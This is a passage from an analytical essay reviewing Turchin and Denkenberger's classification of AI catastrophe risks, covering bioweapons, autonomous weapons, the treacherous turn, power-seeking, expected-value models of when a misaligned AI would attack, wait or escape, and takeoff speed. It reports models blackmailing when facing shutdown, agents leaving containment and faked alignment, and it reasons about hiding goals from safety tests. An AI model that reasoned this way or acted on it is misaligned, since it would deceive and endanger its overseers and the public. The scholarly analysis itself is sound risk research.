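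### Biological weapons

A pathogen copies itself, so a biological attack does not need a worldwide network of vulnerable machines. If a terrorist released several AI-designed viruses at once, the result might be what Turchin and Denkenberger call a "multipandemic". Grey and Segerie say that the costs favour the attacker, since developing a new virus might cost around $100,000 and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion.

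They distinguish two ways AI could contribute. Language models can explain methods and help with failed experiments, which increases the number of people able to attempt an attack. Specialised design tools could propose organisms that do not exist in nature, which would make the worst possible attack worse. Neither provides laboratory skills or materials. By one estimate that Grey and Segerie cite, in 2022 only about 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus.

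Even a successful attack might fall far short of a global catastrophe in the strict sense. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and European civilisation recovered. To end civilisation, an attacker would need very deadly and very contagious pathogens, probably several, and quarantines and vaccines would have to fail almost everywhere. Releasing many viruses together makes that failure more likely because each one needs its own tests and vaccine. It also multiplies the laboratory work, so an attacker who could barely make one virus would gain little from a list of ten.

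The evidence on AI's contribution to biological risk changed quickly. At the end of 2024, a US national commission on biotechnology concluded that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that posed by information already available elsewhere. A group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match the best virology teams at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but tests published in 2025 showed that it already had. Grey and Segerie warn that such tests leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard.

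Some safeguards outside AI are also weaker than they should be. In a 2023 test of DNA screening at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers ordered fragments of dangerous agents from companies that make DNA to order. Nearly all the companies supplied fragments that their screening should have caught, although fragments are not a working virus. The evidence in biology consists of tests like this one, whereas in cybersecurity it includes real attacks. The biological evidence also predates the leading models of late 2026. An absence of past attacks is less reassuring in biology than in computer crime, because a first successful attack could be very large.

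### Autonomous weapons and nuclear warning

Small drones that recognise and kill people became a popular image of AI danger in 2017, when a film about "slaughterbots" spread online. Turchin and Denkenberger think such drones are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe alone. Cheap manufacture and precise targeting could turn large swarms into weapons of mass destruction, but the swarms would have to cross long distances and get past air defences. Turchin and Denkenberger see the drones mainly as a source of instability, because states would be less reluctant to use them than nuclear weapons, and an attacker could conceal its identity or frame a third country.

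Autonomous weapons already exist. Grey and Segerie cite a 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council that autonomous drones had pursued retreating forces in Libya, and they describe drones in Ukraine that track targets automatically. Human operators can also have less control than they appear to, because they may have only seconds to check a target that a computer suggests. These wars have been regional. A global catastrophe from such weapons would involve a war between major powers, most plausibly one in which the fighting between machines spread to nuclear forces before anybody could stop it.

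Nuclear weapons can already cause a catastrophe if human judgement fails. A warning of incoming missiles leaves leaders only minutes to decide how to respond. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a computer warning of an American attack, correctly judging it to be a false alarm. An AI system could cause a war by raising a similar false alarm that nobody questioned. It could also recommend a dangerous plan for "winning", such as striking first. In an experiment that Grey and Segerie describe, language models in simulated conflicts recommended more aggressive action than human strategists did, including nuclear strikes.

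A simulation with no real casualties is weak evidence of what a government would do, particularly one that kept a person in charge of the launch. The speed of automated systems is a more general worry. In the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped drive some shares down to one cent. Prices recovered within minutes, but launched missiles cannot be recalled. According to Grey and Segerie, a nuclear winter could harm almost 5 billion people, which would be an immense catastrophe but not necessarily the end of humanity. The false alarm of 1983 happened without AI, so AI would add to an existing danger.

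### Economic displacement and surveillance

Other narrow-AI scenarios require neither an attack nor any intent to cause harm. Turchin and Denkenberger draw an analogy with ecology, where competition and a shrinking habitat threaten a species more than predators do. If machines did all useful work more cheaply, people might lose their incomes and their sense of purpose. Some might retreat into AI-designed entertainment or drugs and have few children. Meanwhile, automated companies could keep trading with one another without needing human workers or customers.

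Unemployment in one country is a local harm that a government can address by taxing automated firms and supporting its citizens. The paper mentions welfare states and competition law as limits on the process. For displacement to become a global catastrophe, these protections would have to fail everywhere and for generations. Every community would also have to shrink. If a few religious or farming communities kept having large families, their share of the population would grow, and the decline might reverse unless they lost their land as well. The scenario is therefore more convincing as a loss of human influence than as a cause of extinction. Later authors call such slow build-ups of damage "accumulative" risks.

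Surveillance poses the opposite problem by giving a few people too much control. Narrow AI could let a government watch its whole population, and Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a state extending this surveillance worldwide by force while promising to protect everyone from other dangers. A global dictatorship, unlike a national one, would leave no independent countries that could outlast it.

Even a permanent world dictatorship would not meet the paper's definition of a global catastrophe unless civilisation collapsed. The paper argues that it could collapse because such a complex society would be fragile. But that fragility might also end the dictatorship without destroying everything else, so the argument works only if the regime can take over the world but can't keep it running.

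### A decisive advantage without self-improvement

Drawing on Kaj Sotala, Paul Christiano and others, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that AI might provide a decisive strategic advantage without the self-improvement assumed in their baseline scenario. Narrow AI could speed up weapons research in biotechnology or nanotechnology. It could also serve the intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, which already has armed forces, informants and almost unlimited money. The agency might use it to plan foreign policy like a board game, or to exploit data on entire societies. The owner would be using the AI as a weapon, so the result would depend on the owner's goals.

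The paper concedes that this advantage would be smaller than a superintelligence's and might require a physical war. This is a serious difficulty, because if a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the leading state could not take complete control of the world without losses it would find unacceptable, and its advantage would not be decisive. The comparison with board games is also doubtful. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and millions of practice games are possible, while a government has to deal with secret plans and cannot replay a war.

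A lead in AI would also have to last long enough for its owner to turn it into weapons. Brockman's estimate that open-weight models are only a few months behind in cyber ability suggests that some leads are short. Even if narrow AI never made world control possible, the pursuit of that control could still cause a disaster. A government that wrongly believed it had a decisive advantage might start a catastrophic war, and so might a rival that feared being too late.

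### The cost of not having advanced AI

The scheme includes a catastrophe caused by the absence of advanced AI. Turchin and Denkenberger expect thousands of people to gain the means to create pathogens, and they think controlling this would probably take a superintelligence able to monitor many things at once and predict what would happen. If fear of AI delayed such a system for decades, the world would go longer without its protection, and other catastrophes would have more time to occur.

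It is strange to call this an AI risk, because by the same reasoning every death from a disease without a vaccine would be a vaccine risk. The argument makes more sense as a claim about when to build superintelligence, but then it has to weigh the risks of waiting against the risks of building it sooner. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of global catastrophe each year and that superintelligence would remove them completely. A ten-year delay would add about 1 percentage point of risk. The delay would still be worthwhile if ten more years of safety research reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that. If the other dangers carried a 1 per cent chance each year, the delay would add almost 10 points and be much harder to justify. The paper provides no such figures, so it shows that delay adds risk but not that the added risk outweighs the benefit of more safety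 research.

The argument also assumes that only superintelligence would be enough. Better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine production would address the same biological danger. In the PHP case, AI that was far from superintelligent helped defenders find the flaws first. Some of the danger might also come from AI itself, if it gave more people the knowledge to make pathogens. A pause that also covered those models would slow both the threat and the protection.

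As protection, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a global control system with limited superintelligence, like the "AI Nanny" that Ben Goertzel proposed. They also mention this idea when discussing surveillance, and warn that it could easily produce an oppressive world dictatorship.

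## Young AI compared with mature AI

Unlike narrow AI, young and mature AI pursue their own goals, which might even be the same. The scheme distinguishes them by power. A mature AI controls the world and can do whatever its final goals require. A young AI has only recently begun to improve itself, and its abilities are modest compared with what they will become. It also has little time, because its owners may switch it off or another AI may overtake it.

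Turchin and Denkenberger infer that a young AI's behaviour would depend mostly on what it needs to survive and gain power. A paperclip maximiser, a smile maximiser and a benevolent AI would act in almost the same way at first, since none of them would yet have the time or resources to start on its final goal. Building on this, they think a weak AI in a hurry may choose cruder and deadlier methods than a strong one would, so even a benevolent AI could be dangerous while young.

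### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as people pursue money. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected advanced AI of any design to have certain instrumental goals. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He argued that a goal-seeking system would try to model its own workings and improve itself. It would then tend to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score.

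*AI prediction case study 5* assesses this forecast by dividing it into two claims. The weaker claim is that an ordinary AI design could end up with these drives, and the stronger is that it very likely would. The paper finds strong evidence for the weaker claim. However, the argument about young AI predicts how almost any AI would behave at this stage, so it depends on the stronger claim.

An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that anybody has shown this. Power may be useful for many goals, but agents have several goals at once and do not sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.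 Agents that do seek power may want only a little.

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing step with mathematics. In the best-known result, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, the value it could expect to achieve from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They proved that a situation with more possible futures gives at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards to those futures. Suppose a very patient agent can either enter a room and settle permanently in any of three places, or accept shutdown, which leads to a single permanent state. If different rewards are assigned to these four outcomes at random, the best outcome is in the room three times out of four, so most such agents will avoid shutdown even though none of them values survival for its own sake.

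Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a version of the problem that replaces the off state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has three, then by the same reasoning the agent goes to Dreamland nine times out of twelve. Designers could then remove the danger by offering AIs a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would notice that all nine states are much the same, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Developers also do not choose rewards at random.

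A narrower claim survives these objections. An AI with an ambitious, open-ended goal has a reason to avoid interruption and gather resources, and this reason is stronger the less the AI cares about anything else. An AI with a small, bounded task, such as completing a tax return by a deadline, gains nothing from ruling the world. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a companion to their classification, Turchin and Denkenberger similarly limit their prediction of a drive for power to AIs whose goals are unbounded, extend over the whole Earth or include their own long-term existence.

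### The treacherous turn

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns against its developers once it is strong enough to win. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers has an instrumental reason to wait, because it would probably lose an early fight. A friendly AI would also cooperate while weak, so good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong.

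Passing a safety test is weak evidence of alignment if misaligned systems can usually hide their goals. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is misaligned. Aligned systems always pass the test, and misaligned ones hide their goals well enough to pass 98 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls only to 19.7 per cent. If misaligned systems passed just half the time, it would fall to 11 per cent, and passing five independent tests would bring it below 1 per cent. Testing is therefore useful only if misaligned AIs make mistakes in hiding their goals before they become dangerous.

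In tests in 2025 and 2026, leading models sometimes acted against their developers' wishes. The forum post *Breadcrumb Ecology* reports that models from several companies resorted to blackmail when faced with shutdown. OpenAI's agents also left the environment that was supposed to contain them. In some early experiments, language models appeared to fake signs of alignment, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). These results somewhat support Goertzel's hope that bad goals will be visible while an AI is still weak. However, they include only the cases developers caught, and developers would not catch a model that hid its goals perfectly.

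### Why a weak AI might be deadlier

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI must deal quickly with several enemies: its owners, who want to control it; governments, which will not give up power willingly; and other developers, who may soon build rival AIs. Searching for an elegant plan takes a lot of computation, so the AI will prefer a simpler and more brutal one. With only crude tools, it might provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple biological weapon or release a narrow-AI virus. An AI advanced enough to build its own nanomachines could probably take over the world without killing anyone. A benevolent AI would rather not hurt people, but it would sacrifice some lives if its success were in doubt and it expected its rule to do enough good.

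Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that a young AI might kill everyone to remove any threat from humans and to stop other teams from building competitors. They add that an AI that understood human psychology badly might kill people to make the world easier to predict.

The premise about tools is partly plausible because existing weapons are easier to use than ones nobody has invented. But a crude weapon may still be hard to make or obtain, and a catastrophe would destroy much of what the AI depends on. The AI of 2026 needs data centres, power stations and chip factories, all of which need people. The companion chapter therefore adds the condition that the AI must have an independent energy source and a safe location. An AI that had secured both without anyone noticing would no longer be very weak. Turchin and Denkenberger also think that a young AI might enslave some people until it had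 machines to do their work. Killing everyone would be a mistake while it still needed workers.

The time pressure on an AI depends partly on how far behind its rivals are, which depends on takeoff speed. Pressure from its owners depends largely on its conduct, because they don't hunt down a system that is doing its job. An AI would be in the greatest hurry after its revolt failed or was discovered. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine people shutting down the internet to stop an escaped AI, or its owners running a second copy to find the first.

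An AI in a hurry would not necessarily be brutal. Its simplest plan is to keep cooperating, and deceiving one employee or hiding a few copies of itself might take less planning than a world war, whose course is very hard to predict. But in its haste it could misjudge the consequences of its actions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI abilities progress unevenly, so a system short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. This supports the more modest claim that a young AI is more likely than a mature one to cause a catastrophe by mistake. The suggestion that a young AI would understand people badly has become less plausible, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and show good moral understanding in tests that Thorstad cites.

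The premise about benevolence assumes an AI that adds up good and bad consequences and accepts any harm that the benefits outweigh. Turchin and Denkenberger give an extreme example in which an AI builds a doomsday weapon and threatens to use it unless people hand over power. The AI might think this plan worthwhile even if it expected to have to destroy humanity in 99 per cent of cases. Assuming extinction would kill 8 billion people, the expected benefit would exceed the expected harm if success led to more than 792 billion additional good lives.

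Few people would call such an AI benevolent. An AI with a firm rule against killing would refuse the plan, and so might one that doubted its own forecasts. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the reasoning to a defence of communism which held that happiness for billions justified some deaths. Millions died, and the ideal society never arrived. Their argument therefore shows that some kinds of benevolence would be dangerous in a young AI, but not that benevolent and hostile AIs would be equally dangerous.

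### The case for waiting and cooperating

A weak AI also has less reason to start a conflict. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. Such an AI's motive to fight depends on how the expected value of aggression compares with that of cooperation, and a lower chance of winning reduces the expected value of aggression.

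In their companion chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a rebellious AI has two conflicting tasks. Escape requires a small, agile program focused on the outside world, while self-improvement requires a larger program that spends long periods focused on its own workings. An AI that cooperates with its owners doesn't need to escape, makes fewer enemies and can get human help if its self-improvement stalls. They conclude that a fast takeoff is more likely to come from a cooperating AI, which could delay its treacherous turn until it was a full-grown superintelligence.

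This concession considerably weakens the paper's main argument. If the AI turns against humans that late, it is no longer weak or short of time, and according to the paper it could then take over without mass killing. This makes a hunted AI causing a catastrophe from hiding the less likely case.

The paper argues that an AI that cooperates with its owners could still pose some danger. The owners most willing to help an AI gain power over the outside world would probably be military, so the AI might use violence on their behalf. It might also never return to its original purpose, which the paper compares to the Soviet Union spending enormous sums on arms that could have gone to the welfare of its workers. These dangers are real, but the violence would begin with human ambitions and would not depend on the AI rebelling.

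A self-improving AI also has reason to be cautious because it faces an alignment problem of its own. Before it builds a more capable successor, it has to make sure the successor will share its goals and accept shutdown if tests go badly. An AI that had not solved this problem might lose everything it valued by improving itself too quickly.

Brennan-Marquez objects more broadly that, historically, power-seeking agents with conflicting goals, whether species or human groups, have quite often reached non-catastrophic arrangements. The comparison works best when neither side can eliminate the other. It is less reassuring when an AI is rapidly gaining ability, because a bargain that suits it now may not suit it a year later.

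### Major and decisive strategic advantage

An AI that needs control of the world before it can do much harm has good reason to wait. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that an AI might be able to do such harm with much less power. "Disjunctive" means that there are several separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. The usual story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, requires every step to happen, so doubts about any step weaken it. Each separate route adds to the total risk, so five independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 23 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

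In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for any advantage large enough to threaten humanity with catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that controlling the world may be much harder than causing destruction, because a world ruler may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would never have had a decisive advantage.

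An AI might gain a major advantage from one or two "crucial capabilities". Sotala concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI could be dangerous in one of these areas and still be worse than people at many other things. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. It would not always need superhuman intelligence, since a person who controls a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war.

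The AI might not have to escape. People could release it for profit, because they believed it deserved freedom, or because they were dying and hoped it could save them. It might also stay officially confined but run a company in practice, because its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk their career by ignoring it.

Sotala gives two reasons why an AI might act before it was sure of winning. The first is competition with other AIs. Two AIs might each be able to take over the world if they prepared for long enough, but the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each does best to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. The second reason is that an AI might have a smaller goal than taking over the world, such as gaining freedom from supervision or a position from which it could resist stronger AIs.

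In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems of modest ability. These systems attack despite poor odds because they expect their odds to get worse, and people contain them only after they have done catastrophic damage. A disaster that killed tens of millions of people would not be a global catastrophe by Turchin and Denkenberger's standard, but it could lead to one. Sotala argues that such a disaster could disrupt institutions and make long-term planning harder, which would leave the world less able to stop the next dangerous AI.

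This analysis also broadens the range of useful defences. A commenter on *Some conceptual highlights* pointed out that work against pandemics or nuclear war would also help against AI, since an AI might use pathogens or nuclear weapons. Sotala told another commenter that it was hard to predict which specific measures would guard against a major advantage, because that depends heavily on how the technology and society develop.

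### Acting now or waiting: a worked example

Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100 and failure, which ends in shutdown, at 0. It has a 20 per cent chance of success if it acts now, so acting now is worth 20. If it waits a year, its chance rises to 60 per cent, as long as nobody shuts it down, changes its goals or overtakes it in the meantime. If it has a 75 per cent chance of getting through the year, waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.6 × 100 = 45, so it waits. If that chance is only 25 per cent, waiting is worth 15, so it acts now. The two options are worth the same when the chance of getting through the year is one in three, which is the 20 per cent chance of success now divided by the 60 per cent chance later.

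Now suppose people can credibly promise the AI something it values at 30, such as computing time for its own projects. The AI that was about to attack does better by accepting. The patient AI also behaves well for a year, but then an attack is worth 60 and the promise is no longer enough to prevent one. People must therefore offer more to keep the peace as the AI becomes more capable. This fits Shulman's suggestions that developers could build AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy, and that people could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression.

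The result changes if the hurried AI aims only to escape supervision. Suppose it values escape at 40 and has an 80 per cent chance of escaping now. The attempt is worth 32, which is more than trying to take over the world, waiting or accepting the promise. The AI therefore turns on people although it would probably fail to conquer them, and it might kill millions if it disabled power grids to cover its escape. When a major advantage is enough, an AI needs less ability before turning on people becomes worthwhile.

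Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, concentrates on the threat of shutdown. In his model, an AI receives a reward *r* at each step while it runs. It multiplies the value of rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, and it faces a probability *p* of permanent shutdown at each step. If it cooperates indefinitely, its expected value is

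*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

If it takes control immediately, it pays a cost *C* and then runs forever, which is worth

γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50*r* and taking control is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AI gains by fighting if the cost *C* is below about 49*r*. With no chance of shutdown, cooperation would be worth 100*r* and the AI would have no reason to fight.

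Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI's abilities stay the same, so in his model the AI never gains by waiting. These assumptions suit a very powerful AI much better than a young one. If a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, the same AI would need more than a 51 per cent chance of success, even if fighting caused it no losses. If *p* fell to 0.001, it would need about 92 per cent. A weak AI would rarely have such good odds.

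In the model, a misaligned AI has less reason to fight when shutdown is unlikely, but people who rarely use the off switch are less likely to stop it in time. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible with an AI that loses nothing by fighting, because people who expected an attack would shut it down first. That conclusion holds only if both sides know each other's incentives. In practice, developers might mistake a patient, misaligned AI for a friendly one, or shut down a friendly AI out of fear.

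### Mature AI with indifferent or hostile goals

A singleton has no rivals, so it can turn to its final goal. Danger then comes from the goal itself or from a breakdown of the AI. No singleton has ever existed, so all the scenarios at this level are based on argument, although some have parallels in existing software.

The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of an AI that is indifferent to humans. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is less likely than earlier writers believed to kill people for the atoms in their bodies, because there are many reasons to keep humans alive. They worry more that an AI might dismantle Earth to build machines in space. Earth has about half the combined mass of the Solar System's rocky planets, and its geology has concentrated many otherwise rare elements into ores.

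Another AI might leave for space and ignore humanity. It would still have to stop people from building a competitor, so it might leave behind a guardian system that prevented them from developing advanced AI or spacecraft. Life could go on much as before, but people would have no advanced AI to help fight engineered diseases and no spacecraft to deflect asteroids. The AI's projects could also kill people by accident. For example, if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would block the sunlight and the Earth would freeze.

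Turchin and Denkenberger suggest persuading such an AI that preserving humanity has a small positive value. This has some appeal because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI would lose little by giving up that share. But the AI would have to care at least slightly about people, and it might still destroy them if it considered them even a minor threat.

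Someone would have to choose to give an AI hostile goals. For example, a hacker might build an AI to kill or torture people. To succeed, the hacker would need the most powerful AI in the world and a reliable way to give it goals, and would have to get both before better-funded groups with kinder intentions did.

### Mature AI with badly specified benevolent goals

An AI that tries to help people can also go wrong. It might follow a command literally, like the smile maximiser. It might give too much weight to remote possibilities and kill everyone to rule out a tiny chance of endless suffering. A change in its beliefs could make a harmless goal deadly. For example, an AI that came to believe in an afterlife might kill people so that they reach paradise sooner. It might also decide that animals, computers or people not yet born count as "human", and sacrifice living people for them.

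Some researchers would rather have an AI work out what people would want if they were wiser and had longer to think, an idea Yudkowsky called "coherent extrapolated volition". Turchin and Denkenberger see subtler dangers in it. The AI might make everyone happy by stimulating their brains, or replace people with digital copies that have no experiences. It might protect individuals while destroying the groups that give their lives meaning, or treat adults like children for their own good. Human values might also fail to converge on a single answer. Some of these outcomes would leave people alive and comfortable, so they are not global catastrophes in the strict sense.

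Badly specified goals have parallels in real experiments. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in a place full of keys. He notes that these were very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

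This is good evidence against failures in which a superintelligence misunderstands what its makers meant, but weaker evidence about motives. A smile maximiser could understand that its makers wanted happiness and still pursue smiles, because training had made smiles its goal. What a chatbot says it would do with great power also does not show how a system with that power would behave.

### Breakdown and halting

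A ruling AI might also stop working. If it ran power, food supplies, medical implants and defences against other AIs, these could all fail together. Weapons might keep fighting without supervision. The damage would be greater if the world relied more on the AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe technical causes of failure familiar from ordinary software. A hardware fault might alter the part of memory that stores the AI's goal. Each new version might contain new bugs, and the AI could lose control of its surroundings while it restarted. A discarded test version might resist deletion, or distant parts of a very large AI might rebel. An AI might also learn to increase its own measure of success directly and lose interest in everything else. An early precedent is Eurisko, a self-modifying program of the 1980s in which one rule exploited the program's internal measure of value.

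The AI might also stop for philosophical reasons. It might conclude that no observation can justify any goal, or that the universe already contains infinite value, so nothing it does can change the total. It might be unable to prove that its next version would be safe, or it might come to doubt its own existence. Only arguments support these scenarios. People have worried about such questions for centuries and continued to act, and an AI would stop only if its design made action depend on solving them.

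Turchin and Denkenberger also appeal to Alan Turing's halting problem, which they take to mean that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Turing proved only that no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs will or will not stop, and a separate timer can restart a system that has stopped responding.

A capable AI would also have an instrumental goal of preventing its own halting, since halting would defeat almost any other goal. Turchin and Denkenberger judge late-stage halting improbable, and hope that a superhuman AI would design a "safe mode" for recovering from most bugs. A decentralised system, built more like the internet, would resist faults better but might be more likely to split into warring parts.

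The companion chapter, however, calls halting "rather plausible". The two judgements can be reconciled, because the chapter discusses an AI that is still fighting for control and may have to rewrite itself quickly. On this reading, halting is more a danger of young AI, although the table places it under mature AI.

### When the risk is highest

Turchin and Denkenberger think risk peaks during the young stage, but they cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as expecting AI failures to become more likely and more serious over time. The improbability of halting is a weak reason to expect risk to decline later, because halting is only one way a mature AI could fail. A singleton might instead take power and then kill everyone in pursuit of its goal.

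Imagine 100 worlds in which an AI begins to improve itself. In 10 of them, the young AI causes human extinction by crude means. In another 30, a misaligned AI takes over without bloodshed and destroys humanity within a year. In the remaining 60, the AI rules well. In this example, 30 of the 40 catastrophes happen after the AI has gained global power, but people's last chance to prevent those 30 came before the takeover. The peak-risk claim is therefore more convincing if it is about when the outcome is decided rather than when people die.

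Total risk also depends on how long each period lasts, so most of it can come later even if the yearly risk peaks early. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI to pass through its later stages in weeks to years, while a singleton might rule for millennia. A 0.01 per cent chance of fatal breakdown each year would be far below the yearly risk they associate with young AI, but over 10,000 years it would add up to 63 per cent.

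The estimate also depends on how often young AIs rebel while they are weak. If most wait, as the case for cooperation suggests, few catastrophes will come from hunted AIs with crude weapons. Most of the danger will come from a late treacherous turn by an AI that is already superintelligent, at the boundary between the young and mature levels.

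## What takeoff speed means and what determines it

How long an AI stays young, in Turchin and Denkenberger's sense, depends on takeoff speed. People who argue about takeoff speed often mean different things by it. The forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions, some of which contradict each other when applied to the same events.

### Clock time, trends and economic growth

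Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff starts when an AI is roughly as capable as a human and ends when it is "strongly superintelligent", meaning vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Turchin and Denkenberger allow weeks to years for the later stages of young AI, which would mostly count as moderate by these cut-offs.

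The start of a takeoff is hard to identify. Tobias Baumann expects AI to overtake people in some fields well before others, in which case no single moment would mark the arrival of human-level AI. AI in 2026 already outperforms people in some fields but not in others. Baumann proposes measuring how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world's economic activity rises, instead of looking for a starting point.

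Other definitions compare AI progress with past progress. Katja Grace measures a technological discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. If a score had been rising by 1 point a year and then rose by 10 points at once, the jump would be a ten-year discontinuity. A continuous takeoff has no large jumps and roughly follows the past trend. It can still be very quick, because that trend may already have been steep. It is hard to decide which part of the past to extend. For example, extending the trend of eighteenth-century progress into the nineteenth century would not have predicted the industrial revolution.

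Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, close to the recent world rate, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an enormous upheaval. World output might also never double within a year, a possibility that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels "no takeoff".

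None of these definitions specifies whether one project would pull ahead of the rest. Robin Hanson has a reputation for believing in slow takeoff because he rejects the idea that one would, but he argues that AI could make the economy double within months.

### One history, three answers

In a hypothetical scenario, businesses use better and better AI during the 2030s. World output doubles between the start of 2035 and the end of 2038, and first doubles within a single year in 2040. Researchers track AI ability with an index, and each doubling of the index takes half as long as the one before. On 1 March 2040 an AI reaches human level, just after a doubling that took ten days. The next two doublings take five days and two and a half days, and by 11 March the AI is strongly superintelligent.

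This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition because it took ten days. It is also continuous, because extending the pattern in the index would have predicted it. It is slow by Christiano's definition because output doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

Now suppose that governments had stopped businesses from using AI until 2040. Output would have grown at its old rate until then, and the one-year doubling would have come without a four-year doubling before it. Christiano's definition would classify this takeoff as fast, even though the AI itself was the same. Clock time measures how long people have to react once human-level AI exists, while Christiano's definition measures whether economic growth sped up early enough to serve as a warning.

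### Three feedback loops

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the loop Good described, in which AI helps build better AI. The loop can run through software, chip design or chip production.

In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI on existing computers. It might increase the efficiency of pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) or improve the program that gives a finished model its tools and instructions. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. In the production loop, AI improves the factories and their machines so that they can make faster chips.

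The loops run at very different speeds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, while designing a better pretraining process would take months. An AI can rewrite the program around a model in seconds. But this fastest loop is the most limited, because the model inside the program stays the same and the possible improvements soon run out. Large gains require changes to slower parts of the process too.

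In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how a hardware loop might accelerate. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years the speed would be infinite. This sequence would break down long before then, because each doubling of real chips' speed has taken more research and money than the last, and factories take time to build.

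### When the software loop speeds up

The software loop needs no new factories, so it is the most likely source of a very fast takeoff. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the balance between AI's growing research ability and the shrinking supply of easy improvements, as Yudkowsky and colleagues described in 2010.

A simple model expresses the balance as one number, *r*. Each time total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given set of computers can do. The model assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of computers stays fixed and that labour is the only input. It also assumes that *r* stays constant and that doubling efficiency doubles the labour, for example by letting the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

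To double efficiency, cumulative effort must then grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the last, but there is twice as much labour to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup>.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, and progress slows down. At exactly 1 the pace is constant. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

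| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 57.1 months | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

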